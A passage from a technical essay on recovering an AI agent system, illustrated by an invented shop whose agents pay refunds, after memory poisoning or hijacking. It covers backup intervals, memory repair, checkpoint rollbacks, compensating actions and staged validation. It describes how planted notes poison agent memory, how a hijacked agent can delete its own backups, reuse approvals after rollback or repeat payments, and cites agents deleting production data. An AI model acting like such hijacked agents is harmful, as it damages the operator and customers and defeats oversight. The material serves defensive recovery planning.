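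| Model version | Agents behave differently from the ones the team tested | Agents may carry a hidden fault | The exact version in use |

An RPO depends mainly on how fast the data changes and whether anyone can recreate it. The shop may change its agents' instructions only once a week, so it can easily save every version. A queue changes constantly. If the shop sent all its refunds through one, a 6-hour-old copy would lack up to 4,320 newer refunds and still list jobs that the agents have since finished. Ding and colleagues call this second fault "false continuity", because the agent treats a completed task as still open.

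The shop should never roll back its logs with everything else, since they contain the evidence of when the attack began. Skills can be out of date even when nobody has tampered with them, for example if the payment service has changed since the agent learned to use it. If the shop rents its model, it can't back the model up. It can only record which version it used and hope the provider still offers that version.

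Credentials are missing from the table because the shop should issue new ones instead of restoring old copies.

Owners may not know what their agents have stored. Ding and colleagues cite an audit of 2,050 ChatGPT memory entries, which found that the system had created 96% of them without the user's explicit authorisation. They argue that a stored item needs labels showing its source, who authorised it and where the agent may use it. If a backup keeps only the text of a memory, staff have little basis for deciding whether to trust that memory.

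### The RPO when nobody notices the attack

The usual RPO depends on the newest backup being good. Suppose that an attacker plants a false note in the shop's customer files just before a backup is due, and 72 hours pass before the operator contains the attack. The last clean backup was almost 6 hours old when the attacker got in, and the 12 backups since then may all contain the note. Restoring the clean backup loses up to 78 hours of data, 13 times the loss the owner accepts.

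In general, if T is the time from compromise to containment and B is the interval between backups,

data lost ≤ T + B.

The average loss is about T + B/2, or 75 hours here. In 78 hours, the shop pays about 56,000 refunds and holds about 140,000 conversations. In the formula, the 72 hours run until containment. If they ran only until detection, the slowest revocation in the shop's drill would add about an hour.

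To keep the loss within an RPO of P, the operator needs

T ≤ P − B.

With a 6-hour RPO and backups every 6 hours, the shop would have to contain every attack the moment it began. Hourly backups would give it 5 hours to do so. But if the attack lasted 72 hours, hourly backups would only reduce the loss from 78 hours of data to 73, and continuous copying would reduce it to 72. After a hidden compromise, detecting the attack sooner saves far more data than backing up more often.

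Staff also need to know when the compromise happened. If they can only use the logs to narrow it to a 24-hour window, they have to restore a copy from before that window and can lose up to 102 hours of data.

A gap of 72 hours is plausible. Silent failures in the incidents that Paul and Nandy examined took 4.2 days to detect on average, and with that delay the shop would lose up to 107 hours of data. Attacks on an agent's own state are especially hard to identify because the agent makes legitimate changes to the same files. In *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents*, a standard file-integrity checker flagged 52 of 55 attacks, but it also flagged all 32 normal sessions in which an agent updated its own state. The two detectors with the fewest false alarms could assess only 23 of the 55 attacks. One caught 13 of those 23, and the other caught 15.

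The owner should therefore set one RPO for ordinary failures and another for compromises. Six hours is realistic for a broken disk. For a compromise, the owner can accept 78 hours or pay to shorten it, for example by keeping a separate record of every website order. The agents never touch that record, so staff can use it to rebuild most of what the restoration removes.

### How long to keep backups

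A clean backup is useful only if nobody has deleted it. If the shop keeps n copies at interval B, the oldest is (n − 1) × B old just after a new backup. It has to be older than the compromise, so the shop needs

n > T/B + 1.

If a compromise lasts 72 hours and backups run every 6 hours, the system needs to keep at least 14 copies to still have a clean one. That minimum leaves almost no time to investigate, because each new backup replaces the oldest copy, and the only clean one could be gone within hours. The first serious alarm should therefore automatically stop the system from deleting any backups.

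Attacks can stay hidden for much longer than three days, but keeping every 6-hour backup for a year would take 1,460 copies. The shop could instead keep all of them for two weeks, one a day up to 90 days, and one a week for the rest of the year, or about 171 copies in total. Keeping fewer copies can increase the loss, because the interval in the formula is the time between the remaining copies. If a compromise began 30 days ago, only daily copies remain from that time, so the loss can reach 31 days.

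Long retention also conflicts with customers' requests to delete their data. Ding and colleagues note the same conflict in tamper-proof records, where deleting a customer's data would break the guarantee against tampering. The shop can keep a separate list of deletions and reapply it after every restoration.

### Backups the agent cannot reach

The number of copies doesn't matter if a hijacked agent can delete them all. *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* examines agents that run on a user's own machine and store their memory, instructions and settings there as ordinary files. The attacker has access only to text that the agent reads, with no direct access to the machine. Once hijacked, the agent uses its legitimate permissions to damage its own files.

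Locking the files is unsatisfactory. Three operating system controls blocked all six methods the researchers used to try to change or remove the memory file, but they also blocked an update the operator had approved.

To test recovery, the researchers saved a snapshot of the agent's files, made one legitimate change, carried out an attack and then restored the snapshot. They tested backup storage that the agent's own user account could reach and storage that belonged to a separate account. One kind of attack damaged only the agent's files, and the other also destroyed any backups within reach.

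| Backup storage | Attack on the agent's files | Attack on files and backups |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same account as the agent | Restored | Backup destroyed, restoration failed |
| Separate, protected account | Restored | Restored |

The researchers then tried eight attacks on different parts of the agent's state, all with protected storage. Each time, the restored files matched the originals byte for byte and the agent passed a separate health check. Eight successes on one simplified agent are weak evidence of a low failure rate. Even if the attacks were a random sample, a true failure rate of 30% would produce eight successes in a row about 6% of the time. The comparison between the two kinds of storage is more convincing because the difference has a clear cause, which is that the hijacked agent could delete whatever its own account could delete.

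In the shop, the backup service should therefore collect the data under its own identity, and no agent should have access to a credential that can change or delete a copy, including one it could find in a configuration file. Recorded cases of agents deleting production data show that this risk is real. However, isolation only protects copies after they are made. If the agent has already written a false note into the customer files, the backup service will copy that note too.

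The same study measured how much legitimate work a rollback could remove. In 236 ordinary sessions, the median session changed one object, such as the agent's memory file, and no session changed more than three. The averages differed by type of work:

| Type of work | Average objects changed per session |
| --- | --- |
| Coding | 0.15 |
| General assistance | 0.74 |
| Knowledge work | 0.83 |
| Operations | 2.09 |

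The operations tasks included changes to the agent's own configuration, which probably explains the high figure. An operations agent has more to lose from a rollback than a coding agent, so it needs more frequent backups. But the count treats a corrected comma and a week of notes as one changed object each. The researchers also warn against multiplying these averages to cover a longer interval, because several sessions may change the same file, so the figures can't be used to estimate what the shop would lose in 78 hours. In every test, the researchers knew which snapshot was clean, whereas an operator has to work that out after a real attack.

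### Restoring everything or repairing selectively

Staff could remove only the poisoned items instead of going back 78 hours. This is hard because agents build on what they remember. By the time someone finds the false note, an agent may have copied it into a summary or concluded from it that refunds for this buyer need no check.

Asking the agent to clean up its own memory is unreliable. *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) planted harmful memories in 310 scenarios, each with 24 combinations of agent software, memory system and language model, then gave the agents a neutral prompt that didn't identify the bad memory. Where the poisoning had worked, the agents removed or neutralised the harmful content in 86.3% of cases on average, kept all the required good memories in 62.5%, and did both in 56.1%. Success ranged from 21% to 93% across the combinations. The best and worst used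 the same memory system, so a team can't rely on a good result that someone else got with that system.

Records of where each item came from offer a better basis for repair. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, have the agent's software record which memories and observations each conclusion, plan and tool call relied on. Once somebody has identified a bad memory, their method works as follows:

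1. It follows the records forward to everything that depended on the bad memory.
2. It keeps any item that also has support from an unaffected source.
3. It deletes the bad memory and sets aside unsupported memories that repeat its specific facts.
4. It reruns only the affected steps that the final answer needs.

They tested it on 150 invented cases in shopping, travel and customer support. They repeated the last request with the repaired memory to see whether the repair lasted. The counts below are calculated from their published percentages.

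| Method | Fixed at first | Failed again | Stayed fixed | Good memories kept | Model calls per case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Empty the whole memory | 61 | 12 | 49 | None | 4.0 |
| A language model judges what to repair | 116 | 14 | 102 | All | 9.8 |
| Selective repair | 128 | 34 | 94 | All | 5.7 |
| Selective repair, but rerunning every step possible | 126 | 9 | 117 | All | 24.0 |

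Selective repair fixed the most cases at first, but more than a quarter of them failed again, so the judge produced more lasting repairs. Rerunning everything worked best but took about four times as many model calls. The extra calls are probably worth it for an agent that pays refunds. Most of the repeat failures involved outdated rather than poisoned memories, so selective repair may do better after an attack than these totals suggest.

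Emptying the memory performed poorly partly because it deleted some information the agent needed. Restoring a backup would lose less, since it keeps the memories from before the compromise, but Wang and colleagues did not test it.

An attacker could also exploit the method, because it keeps an item if a single source outside the affected set supports it, and it accepts any memory that nobody has identified as bad. If an attacker plants two false notes, one could survive and support conclusions drawn from the other. The experiments also provide little evidence about cleaning up copied memories, since 141 of the 143 candidates passed this lenient check and the method set none aside.

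A simpler approach is to delete everything that came from an untrusted source. *memorywire* (2026), which proposes a common format for agents' memory operations, reports a test of seven recovery procedures on a memory with 30 planted entries. Procedures score higher for removing the planted entries, keeping them from returning and preserving useful memories. Doing nothing scores zero, as does wiping the memory. Deleting by source scored highest, at 0.64. Detectors that looked for suspicious content scored only 0.036, because a plausible false fact doesn't look like an attack. Deleting by source relies on a label that the paper's own format provides, so an independent test would be more persuasive.

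Deleting by source removed four of the five types of planted entry, all except the type the test calls "entangled". *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026) describes more generally how removing poisoned memories can damage what the agent legitimately knows, because they are so bound up with good ones. Summaries make this worse when they merge several sources and drop their labels.

If every memory has a reliable source label and the shop's staff know how the attacker got in, they can remove what came by that route and everything derived from it. If the labels are missing, or the attacker could have changed them, restoring everything from a clean backup is safer. Staff can also combine the two by restoring the backup and then adding back later items whose source they can verify. None of these methods reverses payments or recalls messages already sent.

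### Leaked data has no recovery point

The recovery point objective (RPO) limits how much data the owner can lose, but it doesn't cover leaks, where the owner keeps all the data and someone else gets a copy. Even a perfect backup of the customer database doesn't remove the stolen copy. The shop can replace a leaked key, but not a customer's leaked home address.

The useful limit is the number of records exposed. Suppose a hijacked agent reads one extra customer record a minute, which would hardly show among the shop's 600 calls a minute. It passes the owner's limit of 1,000 records in less than 17 hours and reaches 4,320 in 72 hours. Restoring data doesn't undo this exposure. The shop has to restrict what each agent can read and delete records it no longer needs. Keeping backups longer increases the risk, because each one is another copy to steal. The shop should encrypt its backups and keep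 the keys where the agents can't reach them.

### Measuring what recovery loses

Research offers little help in setting these targets. Ding and colleagues reviewed 435 works, of which 269 deal with retrieving stored information and 27 cover rollback. Those 27 don't measure how well rollback works.

The figure of 27 is an estimate. A second person classified a sample of the works, and of the 19 that at least one classifier marked as covering rollback, both marked only 11. The count also combines works on restoring an agent's memory, reversing a half-finished task and undoing an effect on the outside world, which are very different capabilities. But the survey's searches targeted work on rollback, so the shortage is probably real.

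Ding and colleagues propose a test to fill the gap. Researchers would deliberately damage a working agent system with poisoned memories, outdated facts, half-completed writes and repeated requests whose authority has expired. They would then measure the success rate, the state lost, and the time and computing used, and compare each with a target set beforehand. The test would also have to separate what the system can reverse from what it can't, because a memory can look correctly restored even though the agent has repeated a payment.

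Their pilot checks only whether memory systems keep the information that recovery needs, such as lists of deletions and current permissions. Three systems that stored the full text of events met 7 of 15 requirements, and the tested set-up of Mem0, a widely used memory package, met 3. A program written to follow the rules met all 15, which shows only that a system can meet them.

Later studies have measured some of what was missing. Wang and colleagues report how often recovery succeeded, how many good memories were kept and how many model calls were used. *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* reports how often recovery succeeded and how many objects changed. Both studies used test systems and gave the recovery method information about which items were bad or which copy was clean. Neither therefore tested how to identify these, which is likely to be the hardest step in practice.

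The shop can run a small version of the proposed test on a copy of its system. One person plants a harmless false note in a test customer's file and tells nobody when. The test agents then work normally for 72 hours, summarising conversations and updating files. The rest of the team has to find a clean recovery point and restore it. The first person counts the legitimate changes that were lost and checks whether the note or anything derived from it remains. They should repeat the check a week later, since agents may not use a surviving summary until then.

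## Restoring state and undoing actions

Restoring a clean backup doesn't undo the refunds and emails that the agents sent after it was made. The restored agents also have no record of anything that happened after the backup, so they may repeat work or rely on permissions that no longer exist.

### What a checkpoint saves

A checkpoint is a saved copy of an agent's state partway through a task, and a rollback is a return to that copy. In the shop, this is how a rollback could repeat a payment:

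1. A manager approves a refund. The agent's software saves a checkpoint containing the conversation, the approval and the next step, which is to pay.
2. The agent pays the refund, and the payment service records it.
3. The agent crashes before it saves another checkpoint.
4. The software restores the checkpoint. The agent has the approval again and no record of the payment.
5. The agent carries on with the next step and pays again.

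Wu and colleagues examined 12 checkpoint systems and found that they differ mainly in what they restore. LangGraph and CrewAI, two frameworks for building agents, save the conversation and task progress, but not the files the agent is working on. The agents Hermes and Cline save project files, and Cline lets the user restore the files, the task history or both. E2B, which runs agents in isolated cloud machines, saves the whole machine, including its running programs. None of them reverses the agent's effects on the outside world. *L3M* (2026) proposes an agent runtime with the same limit. Its rewind function restores files the agent changed but can't undo a web request.

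### When a faithful copy is unsafe

Payment services prevent accidental repeats by having the caller attach a unique identifier to each request. If the same identifier arrives twice, the service doesn't pay again. This works for ordinary software, which resends the same request after a crash. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) showed that it fails when a language model writes the identifier, because the restored agent makes up a new one. In a test with a simulated bank, all ten restorations led to a second transfer, while ten runs without a restoration led to none.

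Rolling back an agent can also let it reuse an approval. Zheng and colleagues restored an agent to a point just before it used a single-use approval. A service that checked only the approval's signature accepted it again in both trials, while one that kept its own list of used approvals rejected every attempt. Two trials are very few, but the result follows from the design, since the signature is still valid after the approval has been used. A service that checks only signatures would also accept an approval that a manager had withdrawn after the checkpoint.

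Revoked permissions can return in the same way if they are part of the restored data. Zheng and colleagues cite a bug report about HashiCorp Vault, a program that stores secrets, in which a single-use token reappeared after someone restored a snapshot. The shop should keep its lists of revoked permissions and of used or withdrawn approvals outside anything it rolls back, and apply them before any agent restarts. If staff choose a recovery point from after the poisoned note was saved, the restoration will reload the note too.

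### What "Safe to Resume?" found

Wu and colleagues tested five of the systems on 347 tasks from two existing benchmarks of agents' abilities, for a total of 1,735 runs. One AI agent ran each task and recorded what happened, a second reconstructed which events depended on which, and a third looked for possible failures. A fourth then restored a randomly chosen checkpoint with the system's own rollback function to check whether the failure occurred. The researchers also checked every case by hand and found that 98.7% of the reported failures were genuine.

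They defined five classes of failure. A single run could show several.

| What goes wrong | In the shop | Runs affected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The checkpoint leaves out something the agent needs | The agent remembers checking a refund list, but the list is an older version | 1,166 (67%) |
| The restored parts come from different moments | The case notes say "checked" but the order data predates the check | 489 (28%) |
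| The outside world has changed | The agent relies on an approval that the manager has withdrawn | 198 (11%) |
| The agent takes a different path the second time | An approval for one plan carries over to another | 1,174 (68%) |
| An action happened but the agent has no record of it | The agent pays a refund twice | 40 (2%) |

The two highest figures are high partly because the study counted any difference that could change the task's outcome as relevant to security, which would include many ordinary mistakes. The researchers also built attacks on 30 of the failures, and all 30 worked, but these attacks assumed that the agent was already following the attacker's instructions.

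The lowest figure is probably the most misleading for a shop whose agents pay refunds all day. Few of the benchmark tasks had lasting effects on outside services, so few runs could repeat such an effect.

Saving more of the system helped with the first two problems. E2B had neither problem in any run, while LangGraph and CrewAI left out something important in 628 of their 694 runs, and Hermes and Cline combined parts from different moments in 489 of their 694. But even a complete copy of the machine doesn't record whether a payment went through after the copy was made.

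Changing whether an agent saves a checkpoint before or after it acts only exchanges one recovery error for another. Wu and colleagues tried both orders in 96 workflows that sent payments or messages or changed outside resources, and caused a failure between the action and the save. When the agent acted first, recovery went wrong in 90 cases, typically by repeating the action. When it saved first, recovery went wrong in 93, typically by skipping an action that had never happened. Because the failure always came at the worst moment, these figures don't measure how often these errors would occur in practice.

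The paper proposes that agents and outside services coordinate through transactions, unique identifiers or a durable record of completed actions. It also recommends saving exact values instead of vague references. The researchers found 1,357 such references in the agents' saved state, most often "now" and "current state". If the shop's agent saves a plan to refund every order that is late "now", restoring it three days later changes which orders qualify. The paper also recommends that checkpoints include the required procedure and the conditions for success, so that the agent has less room to improvise on the second attempt. It doesn't test these defences.

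### Identifiers that survive a rollback

The gateway, not the model, should create the identifier for each refund. If it derives the identifier from the approval number, a restored agent that repeats a refund will produce the same identifier, and the payment service detects the repeat. Suppose a backup contains 100 refunds that were approved but not yet paid, and the agents paid them a few minutes after the backup was made. Without stable identifiers, restoring that backup could lead the agents to pay them again, costing the shop another $4,000.

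The payment service must keep identifiers for as far back as the shop might restore data. If it deletes them after 24 hours and the shop restores data from 78 hours ago, the service will accept many of the old refunds as new. A restored agent might also request a new approval, which would give the same refund a new identifier. The payment service should therefore also refuse any refund that would bring the total refunded for an order above what the customer paid.

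Zheng and colleagues propose a more general defence for tools that lack such rules. A checkpoint outside the agent's control would log every irreversible action, and after a rollback a language model would compare each new request with the log. If the request meant the same as an earlier one, the agent would receive the earlier result without repeating the action. If it differed, for example in the recipient, the system would block it until someone explicitly started a new branch of work. They haven't built or tested this defence, and the language model could make mistakes or be fooled, so a fixed rule is safer for payments.

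### Following corruption into what came from it

Correct identifiers don't stop an agent from paying a new refund because of a false belief. Besides copying the poisoned note into summaries, agents may have added it to a search index, turned it into a reusable skill or passed it to another agent. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, October 2026), a survey of 683 papers, calls these later items descendants. One attack it lists produces a skill that remains after the record it came from is deleted.

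The survey's main point about recovery is that a rollback is complete only for the descendants someone has found. The operator has to close every working path, because an attacker needs only one. A clean test run is weak evidence that recovery is complete, since a surviving item may stay dormant until a particular customer writes in. Chen and colleagues therefore want recovery reports to list the items staff repaired and tested, and the stores they couldn't inspect. They also advise isolating suspect items and recording their origins before deleting anything, because deletion can destroy the evidence that leads to the rest.

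Most memory software does little of this by itself. *MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested six memory systems and found that 70% to 94% of the affected items stayed in use after a source became invalid. The paper's method first withdraws everything derived from the source. It then rebuilds what it can from valid material and returns an item to use only if it passes a check. This left no invalid items in use, but that result follows from the assumption that the system has recorded every derivation. The method also returned only 5% to 45% of the items it classed as potentially repairable, so the agents lost much of their stored information.

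Withdrawing every conclusion derived from a corrected fact is often unnecessary. Chae, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair*, found that only about a quarter of such conclusions were wrong. Suppose an agent concludes that a customer gets free returns because its memory says she is a member and has spent over $500. If only the membership is false, the conclusion still holds if the shop requires either condition, but not if it requires both. The selective repair method of Wang and colleagues would keep the conclusion in both cases, because it requires only one unaffected source.

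Chae and colleagues had a language model record only the memories that supported each conclusion. In the longest chains of reasoning, these links covered about half of all descendants, but across the tests they reached at least 95% of the descendants that needed repair. However, the tests used accidental errors and simple yes-or-no facts. An attacker could try to deceive the model that records the links, so after an attack the operator should withdraw everything it can trace and readmit items later.

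Staff can search for descendants in two ways and use the overlap to estimate roughly how many they have missed, much as ecologists estimate animal populations. Suppose the recorded links lead to 36 items, a text search finds 30, and 27 appear in both. The two searches together find 39 items, and the estimated total is 36 × 30 / 27 = 40, so about one item is probably still missing. The estimate is too low if some items are hard to find with both methods, such as a summary that has lost both its links and the original wording.

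The trail should also link every outside effect to the records that justified it, as Ding and colleagues recommend. For example, if each refund includes the identifiers of the notes the agent relied on, staff who find a bad note can list the refunds that depended on it.

### Compensating actions and sagas

A compensating action offsets an earlier action that can't simply be erased. The idea comes from databases. *SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) defines a saga as a long transaction split into a sequence of shorter ones so that it doesn't tie up the database the whole time it runs. The database guarantees that either all the shorter transactions finish or compensating transactions offset the ones that did.

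In a saga, each step T has a compensating step C. If step j fails, the system runs

T₁, T₂, …, Tⱼ₋₁, Cⱼ₋₁, …, C₂, C₁.

Suppose a return in the shop has four steps: issue a postage label, mark the item as back in stock, pay the refund and email the customer. If the refund fails, the software takes the item out of stock again and then cancels the label. It works backwards because later steps may depend on earlier ones. This doesn't always restore the original state, because each step takes effect as soon as it finishes and another customer may already have bought the item.

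*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) adapts sagas to language-model agents. Its example is a trip from San Francisco to Berlin and Cologne with flights, hotels and a train. Each booking has a matching cancellation, and a map of dependencies shows which other bookings a failure affects. The system stores booking numbers, cancellation rules and deadlines outside the model, because a model can fail to retrieve them in a long conversation. Separate agents with short contexts check the plans.

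One of their experiments, in which a delayed flight disrupted a family dinner, showed why those checks are needed. Claude 3.7, an Anthropic model, produced a new plan that left the oven unattended, although the instructions forbade it. The experiments dealt with planning problems, where undoing a step means changing a timetable, so they provide little evidence about cancelling real bookings or recovering money.

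Sagas also rely on a failed step to trigger the compensation. A hijacked agent's refunds don't fail, so a person or a detector has to identify the bad ones first, as with circuit breakers. The shop should then run the compensation with separate software that has its own credentials, not with the agent that paid the refunds. Each compensating action needs a stable identifier too, or a crash could make the shop reclaim the same refund twice.

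*MemTX* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) links compensation to memory repair. When the system withdraws a belief, it cancels the beliefs based on it and sets aside summaries for rebuilding. It marks reversible actions for compensation and records the others as "leaked". It logs that compensation is due but doesn't carry it out. It also permanently labels each tool as reversible or irreversible. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't fit a refund that becomes irreversible when it settles.

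### Holding actions back

Cancelling an action before it happens is easier than undoing it afterward. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets reversible actions go ahead and compensates for them if the task fails, but holds irreversible ones until the task is ready to finish. In a test with emails, the system released all 500 valid messages and none of the 500 invalid ones. It depends on someone labelling each action correctly in advance. It also wouldn't stop a hijacked agent whose task finishes without errors, unless the operator adds a check on the content.

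A fixed delay can give staff time to cancel wrongful actions before they take effect. Suppose the payment service holds every refund for 30 minutes. If access ends 10 minutes and 25 seconds after the compromise, as in the shop's timetable, all 125 wrongful refunds would still be waiting, and staff could cancel them. If every call were a refund, no revocation would be fast enough, but all 6,250 refunds, worth $250,000, would still be in the queue.

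The agents must have no way to shorten the delay. It doesn't help against an attack that stays hidden for longer than 30 minutes. It adds little to a customer's wait, since card refunds often take days anyway.

### Undoing 300 refunds

Now suppose the shop has no such delay and a slow revocation lets the attack run for 25 minutes. The agents pay 300 wrongful refunds, worth $12,000. When staff check with the payment service, they find:

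| State of the refund | Number | Value | What staff do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pending | 180 | $7,200 | Cancel it |
| Settled but reclaimable | 90 | $3,600 | Reclaim the money |
| Gone | 30 | $1,200 | Record the loss |

If every cancellation and reclaim succeeds, the shop loses $1,200 before costs. Usually, though, some attempts fail. If each attempt costs $5 in fees and staff time and one in five fails, the shop spends $450 on the attempts and loses another $720 to the failures, bringing the total to $2,370.

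Staff should start with the pending refunds, because they are harder to recover once they settle. If the 180 settle at an even rate over the next three hours, one will settle every minute. Staff should also check each case before reclaiming anything, since taking money back from honest customers would wrong them and require compensation.

The owner's $5,000 limit applies to wrongful refunds, so the shop has exceeded it even though the final loss is smaller. Keeping the limit on the full amount makes sense because nobody knows in advance how much the shop will recover, and an attacker will prefer refunds that are hard to reclaim.

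### Actions that nothing reverses

The shop can sort its agents' actions by asking what staff could still do about each one an hour later.

| Action | What staff can do an hour later | Approval first? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refund to the original card | Cancel or reclaim it | No, within the spending cap |
| Refund by instant transfer | Ask the recipient to return it | Yes |
| Change of delivery address | Change it back, if the parcel hasn't left | Only for expensive orders |
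| Gift card code | Block it, if nobody has spent it | Yes, above a small value |
| Ordinary email to a customer | Send a correction | No |
| Customer records sent to an outsider | Nothing useful | Yes |
| Permanent deletion of records | Nothing, if no backup survives | Yes |
| Advice that a recalled heater is safe | Send a warning, perhaps too late | Yes |

Staff approval makes sense when an agent's action can't be undone and a single mistake could do serious harm. Requiring it for every irreversible action would cover every email an agent sends, which would defeat the purpose of having agents. Small irreversible losses can also add up, so the actions that cause them need a cap.

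Often the shop can replace an irreversible action with one that staff can undo for a while. Its system can hide a deleted record for 30 days before erasing it, and can send gift card codes an hour after the agent issues them. People then have fewer requests to approve and can examine each one more carefully. Delaying a disclosure, however, helps only if someone notices the mistake before the data leaves, so the agents should have no tool that sends customer records to outsiders without a person's approval.

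## How long recovery takes and when it is complete

After the shop's staff have restored clean data and recovered what money they can, someone has to decide when the agents can resume operating and how much authority they should have. The owner's limit of 4 hours "without full service" isn't enough to decide this, because a service can be running again long before anyone has good reason to rely on it.

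### Three recovery times

A server is usually either up or down, so a single RTO describes its recovery well enough. An agent system needs three.

| Recovery time | It ends when | In the shop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| To a safe degraded mode | The harm has stopped and essential work continues by other means | 10 minutes |
| To restored function | All functions are back, under extra checks | 245 minutes |
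| To trusted function | The operator has enough evidence to end the extra checks | Days or weeks |

All three start when the shop blocks refunds, after the 10 minutes of detection and decision.

Leach (2026), in *How AI is Reshaping Enterprise Resiliency*, argues that recovery objectives should separate restoring a service from restoring trust in it. Leach works for the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, and wrote the article with contributions from Rubrik, which sells recovery software. The distinction is useful despite Rubrik's commercial interest, because a team with only one target could report the same incident as a 10-minute recovery or a two-week one, depending on which one it measured.

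### The recovery sequence

Restoring a backup can overwrite traces of the attack, so staff first copy the agents' memory, conversations, queues and logs, and note the exact model version and settings. They need these records because rerunning the agents later may not reproduce what happened. A full investigation takes far longer than the shop has. Before the restart, staff mainly need to know how the attacker got in, to close that route, and when, to choose a clean recovery point.

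Removing the cause may only require deleting a planted note and blocking agents from reading the field it came through. If no attacker was involved, the practical remedy is to revoke the permission the agent misused, since the shop can't quickly retrain a model it rents.

The shop then replaces the agents' own tokens and every secret they could read. SANS suggests teams ask how long it would take to rotate every credential, human and non-human, and when they last actually did it. Only rebuilt agents should receive the new credentials, because an agent that is still hijacked could pass them to the attacker.

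The rebuilt agents consist of the clean backup plus instructions, tools and software saved before the compromise. SANS also asks whether a team could prove that nobody had tampered with these parts, or could say only that it had found no evidence of tampering. To prove that nobody had, the shop needs a hash of each part, recorded when the part was known to be good and stored where the agents can't change it.

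After validation, the agents return in stages. The shop might run one agent, then five, then ten, then all 20, for 15 minutes each. At the normal pace, the first three stages produce 9, 45 and 90 refunds, few enough for six reviewers to check every one. But even one hijacked agent could take $20 a second if it turned every call into a refund, so the limits at the gateway have to stay on throughout.

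### The shop's timetable

These are planning figures for the invented shop, with each step starting when the previous one ends.

| Step | Minutes | Finished at minute | Outside help it may need |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contain the attack | 10 | 10 | Partners must refuse the old credentials |
| Preserve evidence and find the cause | 40 | 50 | Logs from the cloud and model providers |
| Reissue credentials | 45 | 95 | New keys from the payment service and model provider |
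| Rebuild from clean parts | 30 | 125 | The same model version |
| Validate | 60 | 185 | Enough model capacity for the tests |
| Return in stages | 60 | 245 | None, if the suppliers are working normally |

The total is 5 minutes over the owner's 4-hour limit, and the agents start work 5 minutes past their 3-hour RTO. Old tokens don't delay the restart, because even the order database, which accepted them for 58 minutes in the drill, rejects them well before minute 125.

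With two teams, the shop can cut the total to 200 minutes. One team preserves evidence and then rebuilds the agents, which takes 70 minutes, while the other reissues credentials, which takes 45. Rebuilding can't start much earlier because staff need the evidence to choose a backup, and they can't validate the agents until they have rebuilt them.

A 40-minute margin is less safe than it looks. Suppose each step has a 10% chance of running half an hour late. The shop can absorb one such delay, but two delays outside the credentials step would make it miss the 4-hour target, which would happen about 8% of the time. This figure assumes the delays are independent, but in a bad incident they tend to occur together.

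Suppliers are the least predictable part of recovery. If the model provider takes two hours to confirm that its own service is sound, overlapping the other recovery steps won't keep the work on schedule. Leach wants contracts to require prompt notice of incidents and model changes, and a tested way to leave the supplier. The shop should also agree on a response time and an emergency contact. A backup supplier helps only if it is independent, and Leach warns that two products may depend on the same model or cloud.

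The model provider can also hinder the investigation. SANS asks whether a team could switch to capacity it controls, without a procurement cycle, if its provider refused to process the team's artifacts during an incident. The provider might refuse if its safety filters mistook a file full of malicious prompts for a new attack.

### What 299 clean trials show

The shop validates the rebuilt agents by running them through simulated conversations with dummy money. Many of these conversations contain attacks. A trial fails if an agent does anything the shop's rules forbid.

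If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. At a failure rate of 1%, this chance first falls below 5% at 299 trials, so 299 clean trials in a row show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 1%. If each trial takes 2 minutes, the shop needs an hour to run them ten at a time, or half an hour to run them 20 at a time.

The test is strict enough that it can delay recovery. An agent system with a true failure rate of 0.5%, well within the target, would get through 299 trials without a failure only about 22% of the time. If a trial does fail, staff should find the cause, fix it and restart the count, which adds at least an hour. Dropping the failed trial and carrying on would invalidate the 95% confidence level.

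Agents that pass the trials could still cause unacceptable losses. If 1% of their ordinary refunds were wrongful, the shop would lose about $6,900 a day, which is more than the owner tolerates for a whole incident. The trials can also miss rare triggers. If one customer file in a million still contains a poisoned note, 299 trials with randomly chosen files have about a 0.03% chance of including such a file. Staff should therefore separately test the files that the attacker is known to have touched.

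The weakest assumption is that the trials are independent. Suppose the team writes 30 attacks and rewords each about ten times. If all versions of an attack succeed or fail together, the team has run only 30 independent trials, and 30 trials without a failure show only that the failure rate is below about 10%.

### Why an adaptive attacker breaks the calculation

The formula treats attacks as random draws with a fixed chance of success, but attackers have no reason to behave that way. Even an unskilled attacker who makes 100 independent attempts, each with a 1% chance of success, has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. A skilled attacker studies each refusal, changes the next message, and reuses whatever works. The rebuilt agents could pass every trial and then fail nearly every time against one new trick.

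Such an attacker needs only one working attack, and passing a finite set of tests can't rule out that one exists. *Clawed and Dangerous* likewise concludes that "no static analysis or bounded test suite can rule out unsafe behavior" when agents encounter new inputs and combinations of tools.

The trials are still worth an hour because they catch incomplete repairs and ordinary mistakes. Against an adaptive attacker, the shop should rely more on the limits at the gateway, where the team can learn most of what it needs to know from a modest set of boundary tests. The team should also ask somebody who knows the defences to spend the hour trying to get past them. If that person fails, the result is encouraging, but the team can't convert it into a percentage.

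### Validating first or resuming early

Leach writes, "A system brought back online before its behavior is validated is not recovered." An unvalidated restart may repeat the incident with newly issued credentials. This argument is strongest where the harm is irreversible, as with leaked records.

However, an hour of validation delays 720 refunds, which costs the shop about $720 at its estimate of $1 each. If the shop could cap its worst loss at $5,000 by resuming with limits, and validation would catch any remaining compromise, resuming before validation is cheaper when the chance of a compromise is below about 14%. If validation would catch only half of compromises, the threshold is 29%. Without limits, an attacker could take $240,000 in ten minutes, and the 14% threshold falls to 0.3%.

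So the shop can reasonably resume early if it has found the cause and the payment service enforces the limits. It should wait if it doesn't know how the attacker got in. It can also resume some functions before others. From minute 125, the rebuilt agents could answer questions about deliveries, with access only to the signed-in customer's orders, while refunds wait for the trials to finish.

### Earning back full authority

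At minute 245, the agents are paying refunds at full volume, but staff still check some of them. Even if all 144 refunds from the first three stages are correct, staff can conclude only that the rate of wrongful refunds is below about 2%.

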